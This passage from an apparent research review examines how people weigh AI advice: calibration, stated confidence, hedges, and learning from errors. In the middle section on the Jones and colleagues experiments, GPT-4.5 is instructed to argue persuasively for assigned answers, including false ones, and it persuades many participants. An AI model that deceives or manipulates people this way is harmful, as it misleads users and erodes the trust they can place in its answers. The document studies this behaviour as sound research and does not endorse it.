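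In a 2023 study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, participants who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a similar result for fact-checking. People responded too little to an AI's predictions, more because they overrated their own judgment than because they underrated the AI. If this holds generally, telling people how accurate a machine is corrects the smaller of the two mistakes. Overrating their own judgment would also help explain why participants in the study by Zonca and colleagues kept underweighting an adviser after learning exactly how accurate it was.

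Correcting people's confidence in their own ability looks more promising. Koch reports that in 2024 research by Ma and colleagues, people whose self-confidence was better calibrated relied on AI more rationally and made better decisions with it. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* summarises an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which 754 managers could hire workers themselves or delegate the choice to an algorithm. Many of the managers were overconfident, and giving managers feedback on their own hiring performance raised the share who delegated from 34% to 50%.

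People who underrate themselves need more confidence to be well calibrated, or they will give up right answers. Confidence may also encourage people to check what a machine produces. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, which Koch also reviews, people who were more confident in their own abilities reported putting more effort into evaluating and steering AI output. But the survey relied on self-reports, and people who are confident in their work may also like to describe themselves as careful.

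Using AI can make it harder for people to judge their own performance. Koch describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, in which people solved LSAT-style problems with a language model. In the first, the model's help raised scores by about 3 points, but participants overestimated their scores by about 4. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared when people used the model. Someone who always works with a model may also get little evidence of how well they would do alone, which they need to know when they and the model disagree.

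### The same weight in every case

People who give the machine the same weight every time will make mistakes, even if they judge their own average accuracy correctly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit naïve advice weighting. They studied situations in which people sometimes have private information, meaning useful information that the algorithm lacks.

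Suppose Farid runs a shop and an algorithm forecasts his sales from prices, the season and past sales. Farid also makes his own forecast, which tends to be 20 units too high. In an ordinary week he knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't. In another week he knows that a street festival will bring in enough people to sell 40 extra units. He always averages the two forecasts:

| Week | Algorithm's forecast | Farid's own forecast | Best forecast | Farid's average | Best weight on the algorithm |
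|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 120 | 100 | 110 | 1 |
| Festival | 100 | 160 | 140 | 130 | 0.33 |

Farid gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5 in both weeks. He underweights it in the ordinary week, when his own forecast adds only error, and overweights it in the festival week, when he knows something important.

A researcher who looked only at averages would miss this. The best weights average 0.67, so the researcher would conclude that Farid trusts the algorithm slightly too little. If Farid then used 0.67 every week, his forecasts would be 107 and 120, and his total error over the two weeks would rise from 20 units to 27.

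Balakrishnan and colleagues found the same habit in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and departed from it too much when that information was not. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

A second experiment tested what the researchers call feature transparency, which means telling people which inputs the algorithm uses without necessarily explaining how it combines them. Prediction error fell by 25%. Farid would learn that the algorithm already accounts for the season but not for festivals, so he could see which week needed a correction.

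A third experiment tried to stop people from averaging their own forecasts with the algorithm's. It encouraged them to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction, and error fell by 34%. With this method, Farid would start from the algorithm's 100 both times, keep it for the ordinary week and add 40 for the festival. His own forecast of total sales, which is usually 20 too high, would no longer affect the answer.

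This remedy works best when people can separate what they know from the information the algorithm used. A shopkeeper can easily do that with a festival, but a radiologist who has studied the same X-ray as an AI can't easily say which part of their impression adds new information. A general-purpose chatbot's inputs are also hard to list because it has learned from an enormous range of text. But Farid could tell a chatbot about the festival. Once its forecast included the extra visitors, he would have to stop adding them himself to avoid counting them twice.

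## Do people make good use of the confidence a machine states?

Farid gave his algorithm the same weight in the festival week as in an ordinary one. To vary the weight sensibly, people need to know which of a machine's answers to trust more. Many systems state how sure they are, with a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm not certain", or shading over doubtful words. This helps only if the stated confidence is higher when the machine is right than when it is wrong, and if people know what each level means.

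Calibration alone is not enough. Imagine that a machine is right on 95% of clear cases and 55% of unclear ones, with equal numbers of each, so it is right 75% of the time overall. Anna is right on 70% of both kinds and can't tell them apart. The machine gives the same answers in every row of this table, and only its stated confidence changes:

| Stated confidence, clear cases | Stated confidence, unclear cases | Calibrated? | Anna's accuracy if she takes the number literally | Anna's accuracy if she knows the machine's record at each level |
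|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 55% | Yes | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 99% | 90% | No | 75% | 82.5% |

When the machine reports 75% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the number doesn't help Anna decide when to follow its advice. Experience won't change that, because the number is the same in every case. The overconfident version is more useful once she learns from experience that its numbers are always too high and that "90%" means she should keep her own answer.

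Researchers measure this difference with the AUC, as they did for the chest X-ray classifier. Here the AUC is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the machine whose stated confidence is always 75% and 0.77 for the other two versions.

Anna also needs a better answer than the machine's when it is unsure. If she were right on only half of the unclear cases, she should still accept the machine's answers there, and knowing its confidence wouldn't help her. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes this problem in a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

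### Can people learn what a percentage means?

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether 200 people could learn to interpret an AI's confidence percentages. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw which colour the AI thought was more numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right, learned the answer immediately and earned one cent for each correct judgement.

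The AI was simulated and was right half the time. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the percentages meant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of confidence signal:

| Signal | Median confidence when right | Median confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
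|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence within 50 trials. At first, those whose AI was overconfident accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart.

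The reversed signal was much harder to learn. Participants' accuracy was below chance at first because they trusted the AI more when it stated higher confidence. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower. By that standard, 44% failed to learn the reversed signal, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the other signals.

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers describe each person's beliefs with two numbers. Trust is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right when it states 50%. Sensitivity is how much that belief changes when the stated confidence changes. The model uses log odds, as the radiology model did:

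log odds that the AI is right = trust + sensitivity × log odds the AI states

In the model, someone who takes the AI's percentages literally has a trust of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The average participant started with a trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69, so they thought the AI was 65% likely to be right when it stated 50%, and 29% likely when it stated 10%. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers to reduce the error between the person's belief and the result.

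Trust fell to −1.9 with the overconfident signal and rose to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 for every signal except the reversed one, where people needed a negative sensitivity. Those who learned the reversed signal reached −2.15. The non-learners ended at 0.01, having stopped treating high confidence as a good sign without learning to treat it as a bad one.

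This task was easier than using a real system in three ways. Participants had no knowledge of their own to combine with the AI's answer, and they got feedback after every trial. The signal was also much more informative. The experiment's settings imply an AUC above 0.99, compared with the values of about 0.7 or less measured for language models below.

Even the standard signal was not calibrated. The same settings imply that the AI was right about 96% of the time when it stated 60%, and about 4% when it stated 40%. To be right 97% of the time, participants therefore only needed to find the right cut-off, which was 50% for the standard signal and about 75% for the overconfident one. With a weaker signal, people would probably need many more trials to learn what the percentages meant.

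### Rejecting a confident accusation

People may respond differently to stated confidence when they have their own opinion and the answer has social consequences. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read statements about events such as car accidents and operations, and judged whether each was true. They also saw the judgment of a fictitious AI. The researchers set its accuracy at either 54% or 89%, and participants knew which. Both judgments were on a scale from −50 (confident that the statement was a lie) to 50 (confident that it was true).

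People's ratings were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end of the scale than the AI's when it called a statement a lie, but only 5 points closer to the lying end when it called a statement true. The more confident the AI's accusation, the more people's ratings differed from the AI's. The researchers suggest that people presume others are honest and are reluctant to accuse them. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also gave ratings further from the AI's.

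Some of this pattern comes from the scale. Someone who ignored the AI and always answered 10 would be 15 points from a hesitant accusation of −5 and 55 points from a confident one of −45, so the growing distance doesn't show that confident accusations were less persuasive. That person's distance from the AI's ratings would also grow as the AI became more confident that a statement was true, but participants' distance did not reliably increase in that case. They seem to have followed confident judgments more readily when the AI believed the speaker.

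The researchers also assigned confidence levels at random, so accusations made with high confidence were no more likely to be right than those made with low confidence. Participants would have gained nothing by giving confident judgments more weight, though they could not have known this. They did become less accurate by departing from the judgments of the AI that was 89% accurate. Their own ratings had an AUC of 0.76 for telling truth from lies, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone. With the AI that was 54% accurate, the participants' AUC was 0.57 and the AI's was 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

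### Do hedges help?

Language models can express doubt in words instead of numbers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's wrong answers. An impersonal expression of uncertainty had less effect. Relying less on wrong answers doesn't by itself show that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

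Poelitz and colleagues tested where hedges need to appear. They showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 which piece to place. Participants took that person's point of view and said whether they would accept each move. GPT-4.1 had chosen the right piece on only 36% of these moves.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
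|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Message, description and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Message, description and hedges where the model reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

When the researchers put hedges only on wrong moves, participants rejected many more of those moves and only slightly more of the right ones. They told right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board. No real system could place hedges this way, because that would require knowing which of its moves were wrong.

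The same hedges did not help when the researchers placed them according to the model's own uncertainty. Of the hedged moves, 69% were wrong, hardly more than the 64% of all moves. Compared with people who saw only the description, participants accepted fewer right moves and slightly fewer wrong ones. They seemed worse at telling right moves from wrong ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

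People noticed the hedges but couldn't tell whether they were in the right places. When the model's uncertainty led it to hedge on a right move, participants accepted the move 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same moves without the hedge. The description helped participants tell right moves from wrong ones without any statement of confidence, because they could check it against the instruction.

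### Marking uncertainty within an answer

A single percentage may not show which part of an answer is doubtful, so Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail. Their 192 participants considered eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chosen so that half the answers were right. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw one percentage for the whole answer, and a third saw percentages for the main claim and for each argument for or against it (the "relation level"). The last group saw individual words shaded by the probability the model had given them.

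Shading words increased agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by a similar amount when the model was right (83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (52% to 57%). This looks like a change in response bias, meaning that people became more inclined to agree whether or not the model was right, much like the effect of the warm chatbot in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

The percentages for whole answers and for arguments did not reliably change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own final answers. People who saw percentages for each argument checked less often, clicking a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. None of the three methods improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

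The participants may not be entirely to blame, because the numbers may not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers used common measures of uncertainty and did not select answers for which those measures worked well. Word probabilities can be especially misleading, since a model may give a word a low probability when several synonyms would also fit.

### Choosing between two confident machines

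Confidence scores are also hard to compare across models, because 90% from one model may not mean the same as 90% from another. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz teams in a tournament gave an initial answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The 16 systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

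Stated confidence only weakly predicted whether teams changed their answers. This seems sensible, since relying on it was little better than chance when humans and AI disagreed. In one case, when asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87% confidence. When teams chose an answer because of its stated confidence, they were right only slightly more than half the time, but there were only about 11 such choices, too few to say much about how well the strategy works.

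Teams seemed to respond more to how explanations were written. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation, including length and readability. The presence of quotation marks was the best single predictor of which explanation people chose, predicting 70% of choices. People were also more likely to choose an explanation that shared words with the question. Both features were of little use for judging whether the answer was right, and longer explanations were not necessarily better.

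GPT-4o's ratings of how well an explanation showed understanding of the question predicted correctness 76% of the time, but predicted people's choices poorly. Citing specific clues from the question was a good sign that an answer was right, and people were also more likely to choose explanations that did so. These are only correlations, because the researchers didn't vary the explanations experimentally, and a system that often quotes the question may differ in other ways that persuade people. The results suggest that surface features can sway people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, but they don't isolate the effect of length or fluency.

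### How accurate is the confidence that language models state?

Models differ greatly in how accurate their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The machine that always told Anna 75% would score 0.1875, as would someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25%.

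Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103, while five models scored worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367. The score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Still, users can't assume that a recent model's percentages are reliable.

In a test of newer models, one stated confidence that hardly varied. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 41 financial questions three times each. With only the relevant documents available, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers and averaged 98.5%, but was right 83% of the time. The confidence stated by Anthropic's Fable 5 was more informative. It was right 95% of the time when it stated at least 90%, and 65% of the time when it stated 80% to 89%. The test was small, and Sánchez found that the automatic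 grader marked some right answers wrong, so the models may be less overconfident than these figures suggest.

A model's stated confidence can be badly calibrated and still useful for deciding what to try first. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. For the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine (10%).

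The model's estimates had an AUC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician who took the estimates literally would have expected about 54 solutions instead of 9, but one who used them to decide which problems to try first would have found solutions among those 17 at more than three times the rate among the rest. The model also chose the problems, which tends to favor those whose chances it overestimated, so the results may exaggerate its overconfidence on mathematical problems in general.

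Poelitz and colleagues found that two confidence signals from the same model can differ greatly in calibration but hardly at all in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. In a set of GPT-4.1's puzzle moves, the model was right 53% of the time. When asked directly, it gave the piece it had chosen an average probability of 55%, while the probabilities it gave to the words naming the piece averaged 97%. The AUC, which measures this separation, was 0.65 for the stated probabilities and 0.64 for the word probabilities.

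A model's stated confidence can also fail to reflect what makes a case hard. Adding pieces that looked like the intended one raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the uncertainty the models reported. The models mostly gave a lookalike almost as much confidence as they had given the intended piece.

How well stated confidence compares with word probabilities can also depend on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 56 percentage points for stated confidence and 43 for confidence based on word probabilities. In English, the two kinds were about equally well calibrated.

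On some tasks, stated confidence may not help at all. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could recognise an author's age from their writing. For five of the six, stated confidence was either misleading or unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Average confidence also differed greatly between models, so a high number mostly reflected which model had answered.

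## Does experience with a machine's errors correct the weight?

When a machine's stated confidence is a poor guide, people can still go by how often its past advice was right. But experience can also make people worse at weighing a machine's advice. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a model's mistakes chose it less often, even though it was more accurate than they were. To learn the right weight, people must at least find out which advice was wrong. Experimenters can tell them immediately, but in ordinary use often nobody tells them.

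### Five conversations with an assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on what people learn with and without that information. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. In the first two experiments, participants got 49% right, about the same as guessing. After the initial questions, participants in all four experiments discussed five of them with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

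In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. The researchers told it which answer to defend, instructed it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false statements. Because they chose its accuracy, the experiments don't show how often GPT-4.5 is right when someone simply asks it a question.

The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. They covered questions on which participants had been very confident, two of which they had got right and two wrong. On the fifth question, the advisor always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how often the participant switched:

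| Experiment | Advisor | Confidence in own answer beforehand | Feedback? | Switched if advisor had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | 95% | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | 95% | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | 95% | Yes | 25% | Not tested | 6% |
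| 3 | One-line hint | 95% | No | 19% | Not tested | 16% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4 | Another participant | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

When people received feedback, they followed an assistant with a good record much more than one with a bad record, but without feedback the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance.

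The figures 67%, 21%, 38% and 48% in the paper's abstract all come from the fifth question in Experiment 3's conversation groups, although the abstract introduces them with "Across 4 experiments". That question was the one each participant had been most sure of and had answered correctly, and GPT-4.5 always argued for the wrong answer. In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one participants had been especially unsure about. The researchers estimate that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance, which helps explain why 61% still followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row.

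Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors. That fits Experiment 1, where an assistant with a perfect record had little room to become more persuasive. But in Experiment 3, people followed the assistant with a perfect record 67% of the time when they had feedback and 38% when they didn't. Feedback seems to have both increased trust in the good assistant and reduced trust in the bad one.

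### How much should four answers change?

Four answers are not much evidence, so how far they should change someone's opinion depends on what that person expected. A standard rule treats the initial expectation as if it came from a number of answers already seen, S:

expected accuracy = (S × initial expectation + right answers) / (S + answers seen)

Suppose Hana expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time, and holds that view as firmly as if she had already seen it get eight of ten answers right. After four more right answers, she should expect 12/14, or 86%. After four wrong ones instead, she should expect 8/14, or 57%, so it could still be reasonable for her to follow it on a question where she is only guessing. If she held her initial view only as firmly as if she had seen two answers, four errors would lower her expectation to 27%. On a two-option question, she should then choose the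 option the chatbot doesn't recommend.

The participants in Experiment 1 don't seem to have reasoned like the firmer version of Hana. They rated the assistant that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and the one that was always right 4.1, but most still followed the always-wrong assistant on the last question. This suggests that their opinion changed more than their behaviour did. Following it did them little harm, because on that question the assistant was right about half the time whatever its record. Overall accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

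Following the assistant on the fifth question of Experiment 3 was sensible. Participants had just learned that two of their four confident answers were wrong, while the assistant had been right all four times. The 67% switching rate looks worse because everyone who switched gave up a right answer, but the researchers had arranged for the assistant to be wrong on that question.

### Hints, human advisors and the truth

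Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a line stating which answer the assistant considered correct. They switched 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation. A good record increased switching in both groups, and its proportional effect was not clearly larger in conversation. People may have learned how useful the assistant was without developing any special trust by talking to it.

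Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Across all five conversations, participants ended with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with the human's 65%. These figures include conversations in which the advisor defended the answer the participant already held, so they measure final agreement more than influence. On the fifth question, where the advisor always disagreed, participants ended with GPT-5's answer more often when its record was perfect than when it was mixed, by 35 percentage points. For human advisors, the difference was 6 points and could be due to chance.

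The human advisors were other participants, who often knew little about the question and had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. Some invented facts, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Even when feedback confirmed that such an advisor had been right, the explanation may have given people little reason to trust the next piece of advice. So the result doesn't show that people trust GPT-5 more than a knowledgeable person.

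People could also correct the weight they give machine advice without feedback if false claims were harder to defend. Across the first and last conversations of all four experiments, language models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. Jones and colleagues estimate that the advantage of true claims was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. The advantage therefore protects people least when they are unsure, which is when they are most likely to ask a machine.

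### Why people miss errors on unfamiliar questions

Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In Experiment 2's first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They also rated the always-wrong assistant as making more mistakes. Yet on the fifth question they followed the two assistants equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

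That caution was partly justified, because participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. Someone who disagrees with a machine learns that one of them is wrong, but needs other information to tell which.

People who get no feedback may judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) separately varied how accurate advisors were and how often they agreed with participants. Participants who received no feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisors who agreed with them more often, while accuracy made no detectable difference. Accuracy mattered more to participants who received feedback.

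Agreement can be a useful clue, but only for people who already know a good deal. If errors on a two-option question are independent, a person and a machine should agree this often:

| Person's accuracy | Agreement with a machine that is right 60% of the time | Agreement with a machine that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 66% |
| 90% | 58% | 82% |

People who judge two machines by how often each agrees with them will soon see which is better if they are right 90% of the time themselves. If they are guessing, both machines will agree with them equally often, and asking more questions won't help. People who judge this way would also come to trust a chatbot that tends to agree with its users, even if it was inaccurate.

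Numerical answers can make a bad advisor easier to spot. Jones and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people dated historical events and learned, without feedback, which advisors were good. Someone who doesn't know when the US Constitution was signed may still know that 1450 is absurd. A choice between two plausible answers doesn't provide this clue, and a fluent explanation can make an absurd answer sound reasonable.

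### 160 rounds without feedback

A lack of feedback can also preserve underweighting. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans looked at photographs of 160 faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. The AI, a neural network for estimating age, was right on 76.3% of the photographs. Participants did not learn the right answers during the task.

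Participants' estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before the advice and 66.2% after it. For 91% of participants, copying the AI would have been more accurate than their final estimates. Neither their accuracy nor their response to the advice showed a clear trend over the 160 rounds.

Half of the participants read that the AI was right about 76% of the time and saw its accuracy for each age group beside every recommendation. This information barely changed how they used the AI. Afterwards, they estimated its accuracy at 68.2% on average, compared with 67.0% among participants without this information.

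People moved furthest when the AI's answer contradicted an opinion they had stated with near certainty. When they put the probability that someone was over 21 below 10% and the AI's answer was "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When they started between 40% and 50%, it rose by only about 8 points. The AI answered "over 21" for 83% of people over 21 and 30% of people under it. If that answer is independent of what the participant has already noticed, it should multiply the odds by about 2.8. That would raise an estimate of 2.5% to only 7%, and an estimate of 45% to 69%.

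By this standard, people gave the AI too much weight when they were sure and too little when they were unsure. Their large shifts when sure may still have been sensible, since people who say they are 97.5% sure are often right much less than 97.5% of the time. Their small shifts when unsure are harder to defend, because that is when they had the most to gain from the AI's answer.

### Recovering from one bad forecast

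Even with feedback, people have to judge whether a mistake is isolated or a sign that the machine is unreliable. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, analysed the predictions of 87 people in Britain who played the manager of a flood-protection organisation. In each of ten rounds, participants predicted a river's water level, saw a forecast labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human expert, revised their prediction and learned the actual level. The forecasts were the same under both labels. The first was so bad that following it cost 30% of the player's starting money, while the other nine were good.

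The change in weight from the first round to the second did not differ detectably between advice labelled as an algorithm's and advice labelled as an expert's. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight on the expert's (p < 0.10), or 0.32 more after allowing for participants' initial expectations (p < 0.05). People seem able to forgive an algorithm's errors, at least when they see it do well afterwards.

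The estimate of 0.32 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.61. The bad forecast also came first, so the experiment can't show how people react when a machine they have come to trust fails.

### When the machine gets worse or better

*Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 100 people each solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned how good that move was. For the last 10 puzzles, the accuracy of the suggestions changed without warning, falling from 80% to 20% for some participants and rising from 20% to 80% for the others.

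Liu (2026) reanalysed the results in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. Among people whose AI got worse, 70% of final moves were good in puzzles 11–20. That share fell to 21% in the next five puzzles, then rose to 33% in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the AI's advice showed no comparable drop, so the advice caused the decline.

Only 8% of the participants in Liu's analysis of individual recovery regained at least 90% of their earlier performance, but this target is too demanding because the earlier scores depended on good advice. Even a person who immediately began ignoring the AI would have fallen back to their unaided level. The rise from 21% to 33% is better evidence that people were learning, though slowly.

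*Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong and colleagues, 2022) suggests why. People's confidence in themselves, more than their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. Even with immediate and accurate feedback, they often blamed themselves for bad results, lost confidence and went on relying on an AI that was performing poorly.

People may also be slow to notice when a machine is good. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes a related experiment on designing trusses, the frameworks that support roofs and bridges. People's confidence in the AI changed when it performed badly but not when it performed well. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) reports that, on tasks with a right answer, correcting a system's mistakes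 made people trust it less and think it less accurate, whether or not it had improved. Someone who learned a chatbot's weaknesses two years ago may likewise give too little weight to its successor's advice.

### Small changes are hard to measure

Researchers can also fail to notice learning, or mistake its absence for stubbornness. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each answer, they learned whether the assistant had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 of these estimates from 240 people and found that 67.3% were identical to the one before.

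Some of those people may have been learning. If Hana expects 80% accuracy and is as sure of it as if she had seen ten answers, one more success should raise her estimate only to 82%, and she might not bother to move a slider by two points. One failure should lower it to 73%, a more noticeable change. People did change their reports more often when the result was further from what they had expected.

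But people who never changed a report didn't already know how accurate the assistant was. Their estimates were off by an average of 30 percentage points at both the start and end of a task. Everyone else's average error fell from 31 points to 21.

The weight of advice can also miss what people learn from a machine, because it leaves out changes in their first estimates. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes experiments in which people estimated companies' credit ratings over 30 rounds, with feedback on their own accuracy and an AI's. The estimates they made before seeing the AI's advice gradually moved closer to the AI's and became more accurate. Participants also relied more on the advice itself as they gained experience, but most still stayed too close to their first estimates.

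### Why ordinary use teaches so little

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on real advice often comes late, as with investments, diets and careers. By the time a saver knows whether a pension plan worked, the model that recommended it may no longer exist. On many historical, personal and political questions, feedback never comes.

Even when people learn the result, it may be weak evidence about the quality of the advice. Suppose a chatbot's changes to a job application raise the chance of an interview from 10% to 15%. After 20 applications, the applicant should expect three interviews with the changes and two without them, a difference that luck could easily hide or reverse. People also see only the results of what they chose to do. A bank that rejects a borrower on a machine's advice never learns whether that borrower would have repaid.

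People get feedback fastest when they can test an answer themselves, for example by running code. But on such tasks they also have less need to know how accurate the machine is in general.

### Can questions with known answers replace feedback?

One substitute is to ask the machine questions whose answers you already know. Suppose you ask 20 and decide to trust the machine if it gets at least 18 right. If its true accuracy on such questions is 95%, it will pass 92% of the time, and if its accuracy is 70%, it will pass only 4% of the time. Four questions are much less informative, because a machine that is right 70% of the time will get them all right about one time in four. Even with 20 questions you can't make fine distinctions, because a machine that is right 90% of the time would pass about two times in three.

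The feedback groups in Jones and colleagues' experiments in effect took such a test, and it changed how much they relied on the assistant. Li and Steyvers's participants also learned to interpret an AI's confidence from 50 trials with immediate feedback. But in both studies the researchers supplied the answers, and the later questions were like the earlier ones. The experiments therefore don't show whether people who design their own test would learn how much weight to give a machine's advice on questions they can't answer.

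Testing a language model on facts they already know could easily mislead people. Those facts are often widely known, so the model may do better on them than on the obscure question the person actually wants to ask. People can also be sure of a wrong answer, as the many confident mistakes in Jones and colleagues' experiments show, so the test works only if someone has checked the answers.

Practice in which people are told the right answers can at least teach them how much confidence to place in their own judgment. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants tried to tell human writing from AI writing. Those who received feedback were right more often when they felt very sure, while those without it made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards an AI's stated confidence,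 and that immediate feedback reduced this shift.

Better self-knowledge may still not protect people from bad advice. Liu also reanalysed the 2023 logical-reasoning experiment by He and colleagues, in which some participants received a tutorial. Among those who had misjudged their performance, the average self-assessment error fell by about a third. But when the AI was wrong, the tutorial changed final accuracy by an estimated −1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −9 to 6).

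## What would calibrated reliance require of models and workflows?

People learn slowly from a machine's errors, and in ordinary use they often learn nothing from them. Designers have therefore tried to improve reliance by changing what the machine shows and when. These changes can affect how much advice people accept overall, how well they tell right advice from wrong, or both.

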